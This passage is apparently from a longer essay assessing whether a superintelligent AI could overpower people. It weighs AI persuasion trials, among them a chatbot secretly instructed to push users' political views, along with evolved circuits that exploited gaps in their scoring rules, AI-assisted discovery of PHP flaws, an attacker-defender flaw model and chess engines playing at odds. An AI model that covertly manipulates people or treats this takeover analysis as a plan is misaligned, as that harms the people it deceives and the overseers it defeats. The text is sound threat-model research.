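In a much larger study of persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across the versions of the experiment, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they initially disagreed.

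Larger models did better, but a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added only about 1.6 points. At that rate, gaining 20 points would take nearly thirteen such increases. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reports a similar pattern for single written messages. Later training made more difference. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently of the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

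A model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people 8.3 points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Telling a model to appeal to people's moral values, or to use the patient listening technique called deep canvassing, worked less well than telling it only to be persuasive. When the newer version of GPT-4o concentrated on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

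Giving the models information about the participant, such as age, politics and reasons for holding a view, added only 0.43 points on average. Such information might have helped them find a personal trigger, a phrase that works on one individual because of who they are.

A smaller experiment seemed to show a larger benefit until a calculation error was corrected. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people to debate either one another or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. When GPT-4 was given six facts about its opponent, such as age and education, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64.4 per cent of the time, leaving out ties. Without those facts, it did not reliably beat people. They concluded that the facts had made the difference, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, reported the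 error, and the difference between GPT-4 with and without the facts is no longer statistically significant. Six facts are also very little to know about a person, and an agent that had read years of someone's private messages might do better.

### Would a trigger need so many words?

The best evidence on this question comes from a contest between AI and skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional fundraisers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would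 have written in their place.

| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

The AI beat every group of human persuaders, and no individual clearly outdid it. But it normally answered within a second with nearly 300 words, whereas the coached debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to that pace and length, it did no better than the debaters.

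The effect of limiting the AI to around 50 words a message counts against a trigger, because a few words that reliably change people's minds should work even within that limit. The limit did reduce the number of checkable claims, from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all the groups of persuaders, those who made more claims generally changed more minds.

The AI therefore seems to win by ordinary argument, delivered faster and more cheaply than people can. It does exploit a weakness, since nobody can check 37 claims in 15 minutes, but a human debater can exploit the same weakness more slowly. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

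Getting people to act is a separate matter. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults were asked to sign real petitions after talking to an AI for about seven minutes. In the second experiment, the conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Eight strategies were compared, including stirring up emotion, helping people plan exactly what to do, and a mixture of all the others. They raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 points. If one of them had exploited a weak point, it should have worked far better than the rest. The conversations mainly moved people who already supported the cause, and signing a petition takes little effort. These trials do not show that an AI can talk people into something dangerous or against their deepest commitments.

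The effects on attitudes also fade. In the 2025 trials, GPT-4o's effect had fallen to about two-fifths of its original size after a month. In the contest with the debaters, the AI's effect dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading would frustrate someone trying to control a population's opinions, but it wouldn't matter to an attacker who only needs one person to open a door today.

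All these participants knew they were in a conversation about the issue, so the experiments provide little evidence about hidden pushes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested those directly. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

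Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. One open conversation at the end of the study moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a monthly payment, the hidden version would have changed about 1 vote in 100, too few to distinguish from none, and the open conversation would have changed about 21 in 100.

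The hidden version did badly partly because it had few chances to bring up basic income. The researchers chose a topic connected with work and money, and added features that encouraged users to talk about the economy, but 40 per cent of the targets never saw an argument about basic income. The researchers estimated that those who did changed their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances were no more persuaded than the rest. The targets were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased, and less willing to go on using it.

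Velez and colleagues deliberately gave their two chatbot models restrained instructions, and neither model had special training in persuasion, so a determined company could probably build a more persuasive one. But a chatbot that pushes harder is easier to notice. The existence and surprise conditions are hard to meet together here, because it takes long, obvious arguments to persuade people, and remarks they would overlook have little effect.

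### The dog and its bone

Before any of these trials took place, Barak and Edelman doubted in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that intelligence would bring much power over people. They compared "social manipulation" to persuading a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy. An adult is vastly more intelligent than the dog but may well fail to get the bone, because that advantage has "diminishing returns".

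The contest with the debaters gives this some support. Debaters with years of training and the skill to win international competitions moved people only 3.6 points further than random members of the public did. But the AI moved people several points further than the debaters, so the debaters had not reached the limit of persuasion.

The comparison with a dog is imperfect because a dog cannot follow an argument or understand a promise about next week, so much of the adult's intelligence is useless against it. People understand arguments, promises, threats and bank transfers, which gives a clever opponent more ways to influence them. Dog owners also often get bones back by offering something better. An AI could do the same by paying people, though that takes money, and people's willingness to be paid is hardly a hidden weakness.

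An attacker may need to influence only a few people. Suppose it needs one employee of a large organisation to break a rule, one in a hundred would agree, and one in fifty of those who refuse would report the request. If the attacker approaches people one at a time, the chance that somebody agrees before anybody reports it is about one in three. With a trigger that worked on half of the staff, the chance would be 98 per cent. Ordinary persuasion may therefore be enough for an attacker that can accept the risk of being caught, but one that needs secrecy has to know in advance who will agree.

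### Parasites and complicated brains

Biology offers a reason to expect few simple triggers in people. Many parasites change how their hosts behave. One fungus makes an ant climb a plant and clamp its jaws on a leaf before it dies, which puts the fungus in a good place to spread its spores. The parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*, which reproduces in cats, makes infected rats and mice less afraid of cats.

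Marco Del Giudice, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in *Invisible Designers* (2019) that parasites like these have shaped the brain. An animal that a parasite can steer leaves fewer offspring, so evolution favours nervous systems that are harder to take over. Del Giudice describes four kinds of possible defence. The body can keep parasites and their chemicals out of the brain, as the blood-brain barrier does. It can make manipulation take more of the parasite's resources, for example by requiring more of a chemical to produce an effect. It can use more complicated signals. And it can make behaviour robust, so that when one part of the system is disturbed, other parts compensate.

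The third defence shows why complexity could help. If one chemical with four possible levels controls a behaviour, a parasite has only four settings to try. If the behaviour depends on the right combination of six such chemicals, there are 4⁶, or 4,096, settings. A parasite evolves by trial and error, so it may never find the right one, and even if it does, producing six chemicals takes more resources than producing one. On this view, human brains have fewer simple triggers than moth brains partly because simple triggers got our ancestors killed.

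The argument is hard to test, because brains became complicated for many other reasons. Parasites that steer people may be scarce simply because hardly anything eats us, so few parasites would gain from steering us. Large brains are also not immune to manipulation. The rabies virus, which spreads in saliva, makes some infected mammals, including people, aggressive.

Even if Del Giudice is right, these defences evolved against chemicals, not pictures or sentences, and against opponents that could not study their target. A parasite has to find the right combination by chance, whereas an intelligent adversary can take measurements and build a model, as Dezfouli and colleagues did with records of 484 people. Complexity hinders this too, but much less than it hinders a blind search.

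Another reply is that a complicated system has more parts that can fail. If each part has a 2 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw, a system of 20 parts has a 33 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a system of 200 parts has a 98 per cent chance. Backups reduce the danger because one failure no longer stops the whole system, but an attacker may find a weakness that the backups share.

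Both arguments can be right, because one is about steering a system and the other is about breaking it. An attacker who wants to steer a system has to find a particular combination, and a more complex system has more wrong ones. Breaking the system may only require disabling one part that everything else depends on, and complexity can add such parts. In the experiments with animal pictures, it was also easier to make people miss the original animal than to make them see a chosen one. People may therefore be better protected against an opponent that wants to control them than against one that only needs to kill them.

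### The vulnerable world hypothesis

An opponent that only wants to destroy could look for a weakness in the physical world that people depend on instead of in anyone's mind. Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

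Bostrom illustrates the idea with nuclear weapons. They require rare materials and large factories, so only governments have built them. Physicists did not choose these requirements and could not have known about them before doing the research. If anyone had been able to cause a nuclear explosion with household materials, some people would have done so, and cities might have become impossible to live in.

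Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they first leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, countries cannot reliably solve problems that need them all to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that, for almost any weapon, somebody would be willing to use it. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people today.

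The fact that nobody has drawn a black ball so far rules out only a high proportion of black balls. If one important invention in a thousand is black, people who had already made a thousand would have had a 37 per cent chance of getting this far safely, and would face a 63 per cent chance of drawing at least one black ball in the next thousand. A superintelligence that invented much faster would get through those next thousand draws sooner. But inventions are not random draws, because people can see some dangers coming and can choose what to work on.

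Expert judgment is also a mixed guide. The physicists who ruled out setting fire to the atmosphere were right. But Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer, said that the atomic bomb "will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives" (Nielsen, 2024, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*). Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, but nothing in that experience suggested that two lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city when brought together.

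Nielsen argues that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on existing defenses as well as the laws of nature. A germ that would devastate one population may do little harm to one that is already immune, and a missile is less dangerous to a country that built an effective shield first. The order of invention therefore matters, and defenders can remove some weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Nielsen also allows for "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what people had prepared. One example would be a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth, though Nielsen considers it implausible. He is more worried about the possibility of machines that copy themselves and are hard to stop.

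Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis and the claim about superintelligence could each be true without the other. Bostrom mainly worries about a technology so easy that a small group of people could use it. A superintelligence might succeed with something far too difficult for them, so it could find a weakness to exploit even if the hypothesis is false. If the hypothesis is true, easy destruction is possible, but that would not give a superintelligence an easy way to *control* people. The destruction might also wreck the power stations and factories that the superintelligence runs on. An AI that still needed those would have to find a less destructive intervention or build replacements first.

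## Do stronger searchers find openings that everyone else missed?

An attacker has to find a weak point before using it. In a real conflict, it is hard to tell whether an untried attack is impossible or merely overlooked. This is easier to tell when a machine searches for something people have sought for years and anyone can check the result.

### Two historical experiments with evolved circuits

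The best-known examples are decades old and used programs far simpler than any modern AI. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had a program design an electronic circuit by trial and error. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment in detail. The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, using 100 cells on a reconfigurable chip and no clock. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times too fast to time such slow waves by itself, and many people thought the task impossible.

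A string of 1,800 bits set the wiring and function of the cells. The program began with 50 random strings. It loaded each into the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of sound, and scored the string by how much the chip's output differed between the two tones. It then made new strings by recombining existing ones, favoring those with better scores, and flipping a few bits. None of the first 50 circuits could tell the two tones apart at all, but by about generation 4,100 the best circuit did it perfectly.

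The run lasted 5,000 generations, or roughly 250,000 trials, and took two to three weeks. Since 1,800 bits allow about 10⁵⁴² settings, the program tried almost none of them. It succeeded because small improvements raised its score. Earlier attempts, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed.

Thompson then froze cells one by one to see which mattered. The circuit needed only 32, and some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output. Freezing one of them still ruined the circuit. Thompson suggests that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects.

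An engineer would have ruled out such a design, because engineers keep circuits manageable by dividing them into parts and restricting how the parts interact. This deliberately leaves much of what silicon can do unused. Thompson's program scored circuits only on their output, so it could use effects that nobody had planned for.

In 2002, Bird and Layzell reported a similar surprise in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. Their program had to use ten transistors to build an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Random circuits hardly ever oscillate, so Layzell also gave points for a strong output of any kind. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily, apparently by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. They used the circuit board's metal tracks as an aerial.

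How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* retells this story as a warning about superintelligence and says the circuit settled on a reliable wave, much like that of an engineered oscillator. The real signal was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly, but it stayed steady enough for the two milliseconds when the program measured it. The program had therefore found a gap in the scoring rule, not a better way to build an oscillator.

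Both experiments show that a blind search can find a channel its designers never considered. They don't show that the programs were more capable than their designers overall, since neither program knew anything about electronics or could do anything else. An engineer would have found Thompson's task trivially easy with a clock signal.

The discoveries were also fragile. Thompson's circuit worked within the ten-degree temperature range it had evolved in, but began to fail outside it. When he moved the best design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, although another hundred generations of evolution restored it. One of Bird and Layzell's oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. When they simulated one of the circuits with all the stray electrical effects they expected, it did not oscillate.

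An attacker that needs this kind of physical detail may have to experiment on the target itself, which risks detection. If each trial had a one-in-a-million chance of raising the alarm, 250,000 trials would have about a 22 per cent chance of raising it. At one in 10,000 per trial, they would almost certainly raise it. A more intelligent agent would presumably need far fewer trials, but it would still need some way to learn how the target chip differs from others.

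### Ideas that mathematicians missed

Mathematics is a fairly clean test of discovery. A machine looking for a proof can fail any number of times without alerting anyone, and software can check whether it has succeeded. Mathematics also nearly satisfies the existence condition in advance, because mathematicians expect most well-posed conjectures to have either a proof or a disproof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about sets of equations such as

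x₁ − x₂ = 1, x₂ − x₃ = 1, x₁ − x₃ = 3

in which numbers wrap round after a fixed total, like hours on a clock. If they wrap round after 5, the first two equations imply that x₁ − x₃ is 2, so the third must fail. When all the equations can hold together, solving them is easy, because choosing one unknown determines the others connected to it. The conjecture says that a few conflicts are enough to make the problem extremely hard. Even if some choice satisfies 99 per cent of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1 per cent is NP-hard when the numbers wrap round at a large enough total. "NP-hard" means that a fast method would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

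Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her husband published her first reactions to the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called the construction "alien craziness". Here, a code rewrites a possible solution in a long, repetitive form so that someone can test it by reading only a few symbols. Earlier attempts had relied on two established codes and got stuck. She also complained that the paper used previous work without explaining why known impossibility results didn't rule out that use.

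It is less clear how far the idea was beyond human reach. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT heard rumours of the proof on 11 September. Three days later, he and two students posted a 95-page proof of a weaker result, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. According to 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), Minzer had spent seven years on related problems, and the students had used a new code of their own. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be another proof of the full conjecture that uses a more natural code. So people were approaching the same result, perhaps by a different method, and the AI may have saved them years of work rather than found something they never could have.

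Some other results surprised experts more. In 2007 Aaronson and the mathematician Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently if it could consult a suitable source of yes-or-no answers. The AI proved that it could, though most specialists expected the opposite. Another paper proves a limit on how irregularly prime numbers can be spaced. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) quotes the mathematician Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the stronger Riemann hypothesis. Yet the prime-number paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Apparently, thousands of experts can miss an idea even when the methods it combines have already been published.

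Leech and colleagues also report the failures, which most collections of discoveries leave out. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and got results on 372 of them, or about 9 per cent. About 63 per cent of those results were full solutions, so about 6 per cent of all the problems were fully solved. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

These results were cheap by the standards of research. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each took $100 to $1,000 of computing, though at least one of the largest took much more. If each failed attempt had cost as much as a successful one, the total would be about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, which is low enough that a searcher can afford to fail nine times out of ten.

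Clever people had spent decades on many of these problems without solving them, so their failure was weak evidence that no solution was within reach. These results therefore weaken one argument against the moth-trap story, that clever people would already have found any decisive openings that existed. But unlike a mathematician working on a conjecture, someone looking for a way to defeat a government faces an opponent that can watch them and adapt, and has no exact statement of what would count as success.

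### The flaws in PHP

Software is more like mathematics than like governments, because an attacker can copy a program, test it in private, and use what it finds against everyone who runs that program.

PHP is a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers at the company Calif, with help from AI, discovered that two flaws in PHP could let an attacker take over a server. The flaws had been there for more than a decade. Researchers had found bugs of this sort in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them, so the maintainers left them unfixed. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that the maintainers had known of the problem.

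People had therefore already seen part of this opening but did not know it was dangerous. The AI-assisted team turned a harmless-looking bug into a serious threat, then told the people who could fix it.

Calif and the PHP Foundation spent months preparing so that the largest web hosts could install fixes before the public release on 21 October. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The lead was shorter than that suggests. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the release. Whittaker thinks that some skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Whittaker also says the details largely stayed secret, whereas Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, says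 they leaked ahead of the planned announcement.

Attempts multiplied once the fixes were public, but there were few confirmed victims. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that, as of late October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers. In at least one serious breach, a suspected China-linked group took control of 25 servers with an AI-assisted attack, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026).

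By December, people were asking whether the alarm had been excessive, a question Irei (2026) takes up in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. The small number of victims doesn't answer this question, because the months of preparation were meant to keep that number small. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation had also temporarily limited access to their sites, which they could do without understanding the flaw. Whittaker partly credits luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. In late November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw had reopened the same route.

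PHP was also an unusually prominent case. The security news site CyberScoop described the wider pattern in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they were not novel, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

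This is evidence that AI has so far helped ordinary attackers mainly by increasing their output. It is weaker evidence about what a much more capable agent would find. These attackers mostly used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. Attackers also have little reason to look for new methods while old ones still work. And the agency could count only attacks that somebody had noticed.

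### How many flaws can a defender afford to miss?

A defender has to deal with every serious flaw, whereas an attacker may need only one. Suppose a program contains N flaws. For each, let p be the probability that the attacker finds it, and q the probability that the defender finds and fixes it first. If the two searches are independent, the attacker ends up with a usable copy of that flaw with probability p(1 − q). The chance that the attacker keeps at least one is

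1 − (1 − p(1 − q))ᴺ

This has the same form as the chance that a pest population contains a resistant member, except that here a large N helps the attacker.

If there are N = 100 flaws and the attacker finds each with probability p = 0.1, a defender who fixes 90 per cent of them first leaves the attacker a 1 per cent chance of finding any given flaw unfixed, and a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one. If the defender fixes 99 per cent, the attacker's chance of finding at least one falls to about 10 per cent. The second defender finds only slightly more flaws but misses a tenth as many, and the attacker can use only the flaws the defender misses.

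A stronger attacker can cancel that improvement. If p rises from 0.1 to 1, the attacker finds every flaw, and a defender who fixes 99 per cent of them is back to a 63 per cent chance of losing. To cut that chance to 1 per cent, the defender would have to fix each flaw with probability 99.99 per cent. A smaller program also helps the defender. With ten flaws instead of 100, a defender who fixes 99 per cent has about a 10 per cent chance of losing to an attacker who finds every flaw, down from 63 per cent.

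The value of q also depends on whether websites install the fixes. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP when the fixes came out. If researchers find 99 per cent of flaws in time but a website installs only 90 per cent of the fixes, q is about 0.89. An attacker with p = 0.1 then has a 67 per cent chance of finding an opening, which is worse for the website than having less thorough researchers but installing every fix.

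The model's weakest assumption is that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use the same AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, and a defender who searches first may leave the attacker almost nothing. But a superintelligence might recognise a type of flaw that the defender's tools always miss. It would then need only one flaw of that type, however well the defender dealt with the other 99. More searching with the same tools would not help the defender, although a mathematical proof that the program has no flaws of that type would.

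An attacker that keeps one flaw may still not win. If it has to get through three separate systems, and each has an independent 63 per cent chance of containing a usable flaw, its chance of getting through all three is about 25 per cent.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that in some kinds of conflict, including the search for software flaws, extra investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. The formula reproduces this pattern if both sides have the same chance of finding any given flaw and the defender always gets to fix what it finds.

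| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws left to the attacker, on average, out of 100 | Attacker's chance of keeping at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | more than 99% |
| 50% | 25 | almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

When attacker and defender both search badly, most flaws stay hidden. As they improve, the attacker starts to find flaws the defender missed, and the danger peaks when each finds about half. After that, the defender finds nearly everything the attacker could have used. More capable AI might therefore make software less safe for some years and then safer than ever.

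That hopeful outcome depends on the defender keeping up with the attacker. If the attacker finds every flaw and the defender still finds only 90 per cent, the attacker is almost certain to have one left to use. Fixing flaws also takes people, and Whittaker notes that reports of bugs in PHP are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same. New code also brings new flaws, so a defender that reaches 99.9 per cent has to keep finding that share.

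### Can people learn what a machine has found?

A machine's advantage in finding openings need not last if people can learn the ones it finds. Chess provides a direct test. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that human players did not already have.

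The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal calculations that matched particular kinds of decision. They compared these with patterns from human games to remove familiar ideas. They also tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each idea from a few example positions, and discarded those it couldn't.

Four top grandmasters then solved a set of chess puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's answers, and solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set. Some of AlphaZero's answers broke ordinary chess principles, for example by giving up material for a distant advantage, so the grandmasters were probably learning more than how to apply familiar rules.

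With four players and no comparison group, some of the improvement could be due to practice or chance. The researchers had also kept only ideas that a weaker program could learn, so the result shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but not how many. Solving a puzzle is also easier than using the idea in a game, because a player given a puzzle knows there is something to find.

Mathematicians have had to learn without such a selection. Moshkovitz at first found the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture almost impossible to read without AI help. She studied it with Khot, Minzer, other experts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Aaronson (2026) records in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that she gave two talks on the proof in the last week of October and a three-hour public lecture on 4 November, about four weeks after its release. By then she described the "alien" construction as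 a version of one of the established codes with an added test for noise.

Other AI systems can speed this up. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, reports that computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked Anthropic's model Claude for a better-written version of the proof and got one. Gasarch expects people will eventually understand the released proofs and correct them where necessary, but repeats that this "will take time".

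People can also go beyond what they are shown. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946, about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. The model borrowed ideas from a distant part of mathematics, an approach that human mathematicians hadn't found in 80 years. Once they had seen it, they substantially improved on the model's result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine.

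So far, people seem much better at understanding machine discoveries than at anticipating them. That helps a defender who sees the discovery early, as the maintainers of PHP did, but it helps much less against an attacker who keeps the discovery secret until using it. The grandmasters had AlphaZero's answers, and Moshkovitz had the complete proof and a month to study it, whereas the victims of a hidden attack would have to work backwards from the damage.

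## How large a disadvantage can superior skill overcome?

An attacker that finds an opening still has to use it against an opponent who may have far more people, money and equipment. Chess provides better measurements than any other contest of how far skill can make up for such a disadvantage. Nobody can rerun a war with slightly different armies, but chess players can vary the forces each side starts with. Strong players have long given weaker ones "odds", which means starting the game without one or more of their own pieces. Chess programs, called engines, have now played over a million games at odds against people.

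### What a rating gap means

Chess players measure skill in Elo ratings. A master is rated about 2200, and Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, about 2850. If your opponent's rating is D points higher than yours, your expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

When the players' ratings are equal, D is 0 and each player's expected score, E, is a half. With a gap of 400 points, the weaker player's expected score is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. With a gap of 1,500 points, D/400 is 3.75 and 10^3.75 is about 5,620, so the weaker player can expect about one point in 5,600 games. The formula is crude for gaps this large, since the weaker player's rare points would probably come from illness or a software crash.

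The formula assumes that both players start with all their pieces. Games in which the stronger player starts without a piece can be used to measure that piece's value in rating points. If removing a knight makes an even match between players 1,000 points apart, the knight is worth 1,000 points for those two players.

A knight's value in rating points depends on how strong the players are. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who now helps run the best odds engines, has estimated that a knight is worth about 1,000 points when the weaker player is an international master, the title just below grandmaster. It was worth about 600 when Kaufman, rated about 2400, played students rated about 1800, and perhaps 50 between eight-year-olds, who lose pieces by accident so often that an extra knight makes little difference.

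### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal tested how many extra pieces an ordinary player would need to beat Stockfish 14, an engine with an estimated rating of 3549. Titotal reported a rating of about 1100, which gives an expected score of about 1 in 1.3 million against the engine with equal pieces.

With an extra queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. With two extra bishops, titotal split the first four games evenly and estimated a win rate of about 50 per cent. With an extra rook, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win, a win rate of roughly 2 per cent.

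titotal won by avoiding gross mistakes and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. In the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Excluding the kings, titotal started with 39 points and Stockfish, without its queen, with 30, so titotal had 30 per cent more. If they exchanged all the knights and bishops, titotal would have 27 points to Stockfish's 18, or 50 per cent more. Exchanging pieces also left the engine fewer ways to set traps.

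The rook helped less than its 5 points suggest because it starts in a corner and usually becomes active late in the game. Until then, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish with equal pieces, and lost most of the lead.

titotal was answering a comparison by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, between humanity fighting an advanced AI and an amateur playing a grandmaster. titotal's reply was that an amateur can beat a grandmaster, given an extra queen. That is true, but the experiment greatly overstated how much the queen is worth, because Stockfish wasn't built to play without one.

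### Engines built for odds

Stockfish chooses the move that does best against the opponent's strongest replies. This makes it extremely hard to beat when the pieces are equal. When it is a queen down, every move loses against the strongest replies, so this method gives it little basis for preferring moves that a human would find hard to answer.

Volunteers from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine project, built versions of the engine that account for human mistakes. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) gives the queen-odds version a rating of 2000 to 2700, depending on how much time the human had. titotal's rating for "rapid" games on Lichess, the website where these engines play, was about 1600. If the 2000 is also a Lichess rating, as it seems to be, the formula predicts that titotal would score about 9 per cent against this version with an extra queen, compared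 with the 90 per cent titotal scored against Stockfish.

Engines' results at knight odds also surprised grandmasters. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the best earlier result was by the engine Komodo Dragon, which won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters. A specially trained version of Leela then won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman.

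In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, played 16 games of blitz, or fast chess, against the knight-odds version of Leela. He had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he won the first game, drew two and lost thirteen. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) also describes the 14–2 defeat. Nakamura had planned to play only three games but stayed to try for a second win. He talked to his audience throughout and probably resigned some games too early, but other players from the world's top 50 had done worse, scoring 4 per cent in 80 games without a win.

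Nakamura lost again, 9.5 to 4.5, in a later match that he started a rook ahead. He had expected the larger handicap to make more difference, according to Kaufman (2025) in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

| Engine's handicap | Human opponent | Time per player | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 83% |
| Knight | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 88% |
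| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 68% |
| Rook | Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 71% |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 41% |

### Slow games in Jerusalem

Christopher Whittington, who has written chess programs since 1980, objected that blitz proves nothing because people overlook simple things when they have no time. In the same exchange, Kaufman (2026, *Queen for Knight challenge*) replied that strong players rarely agree to long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in long games. He accepted that the engines would be several hundred points weaker in slow games.

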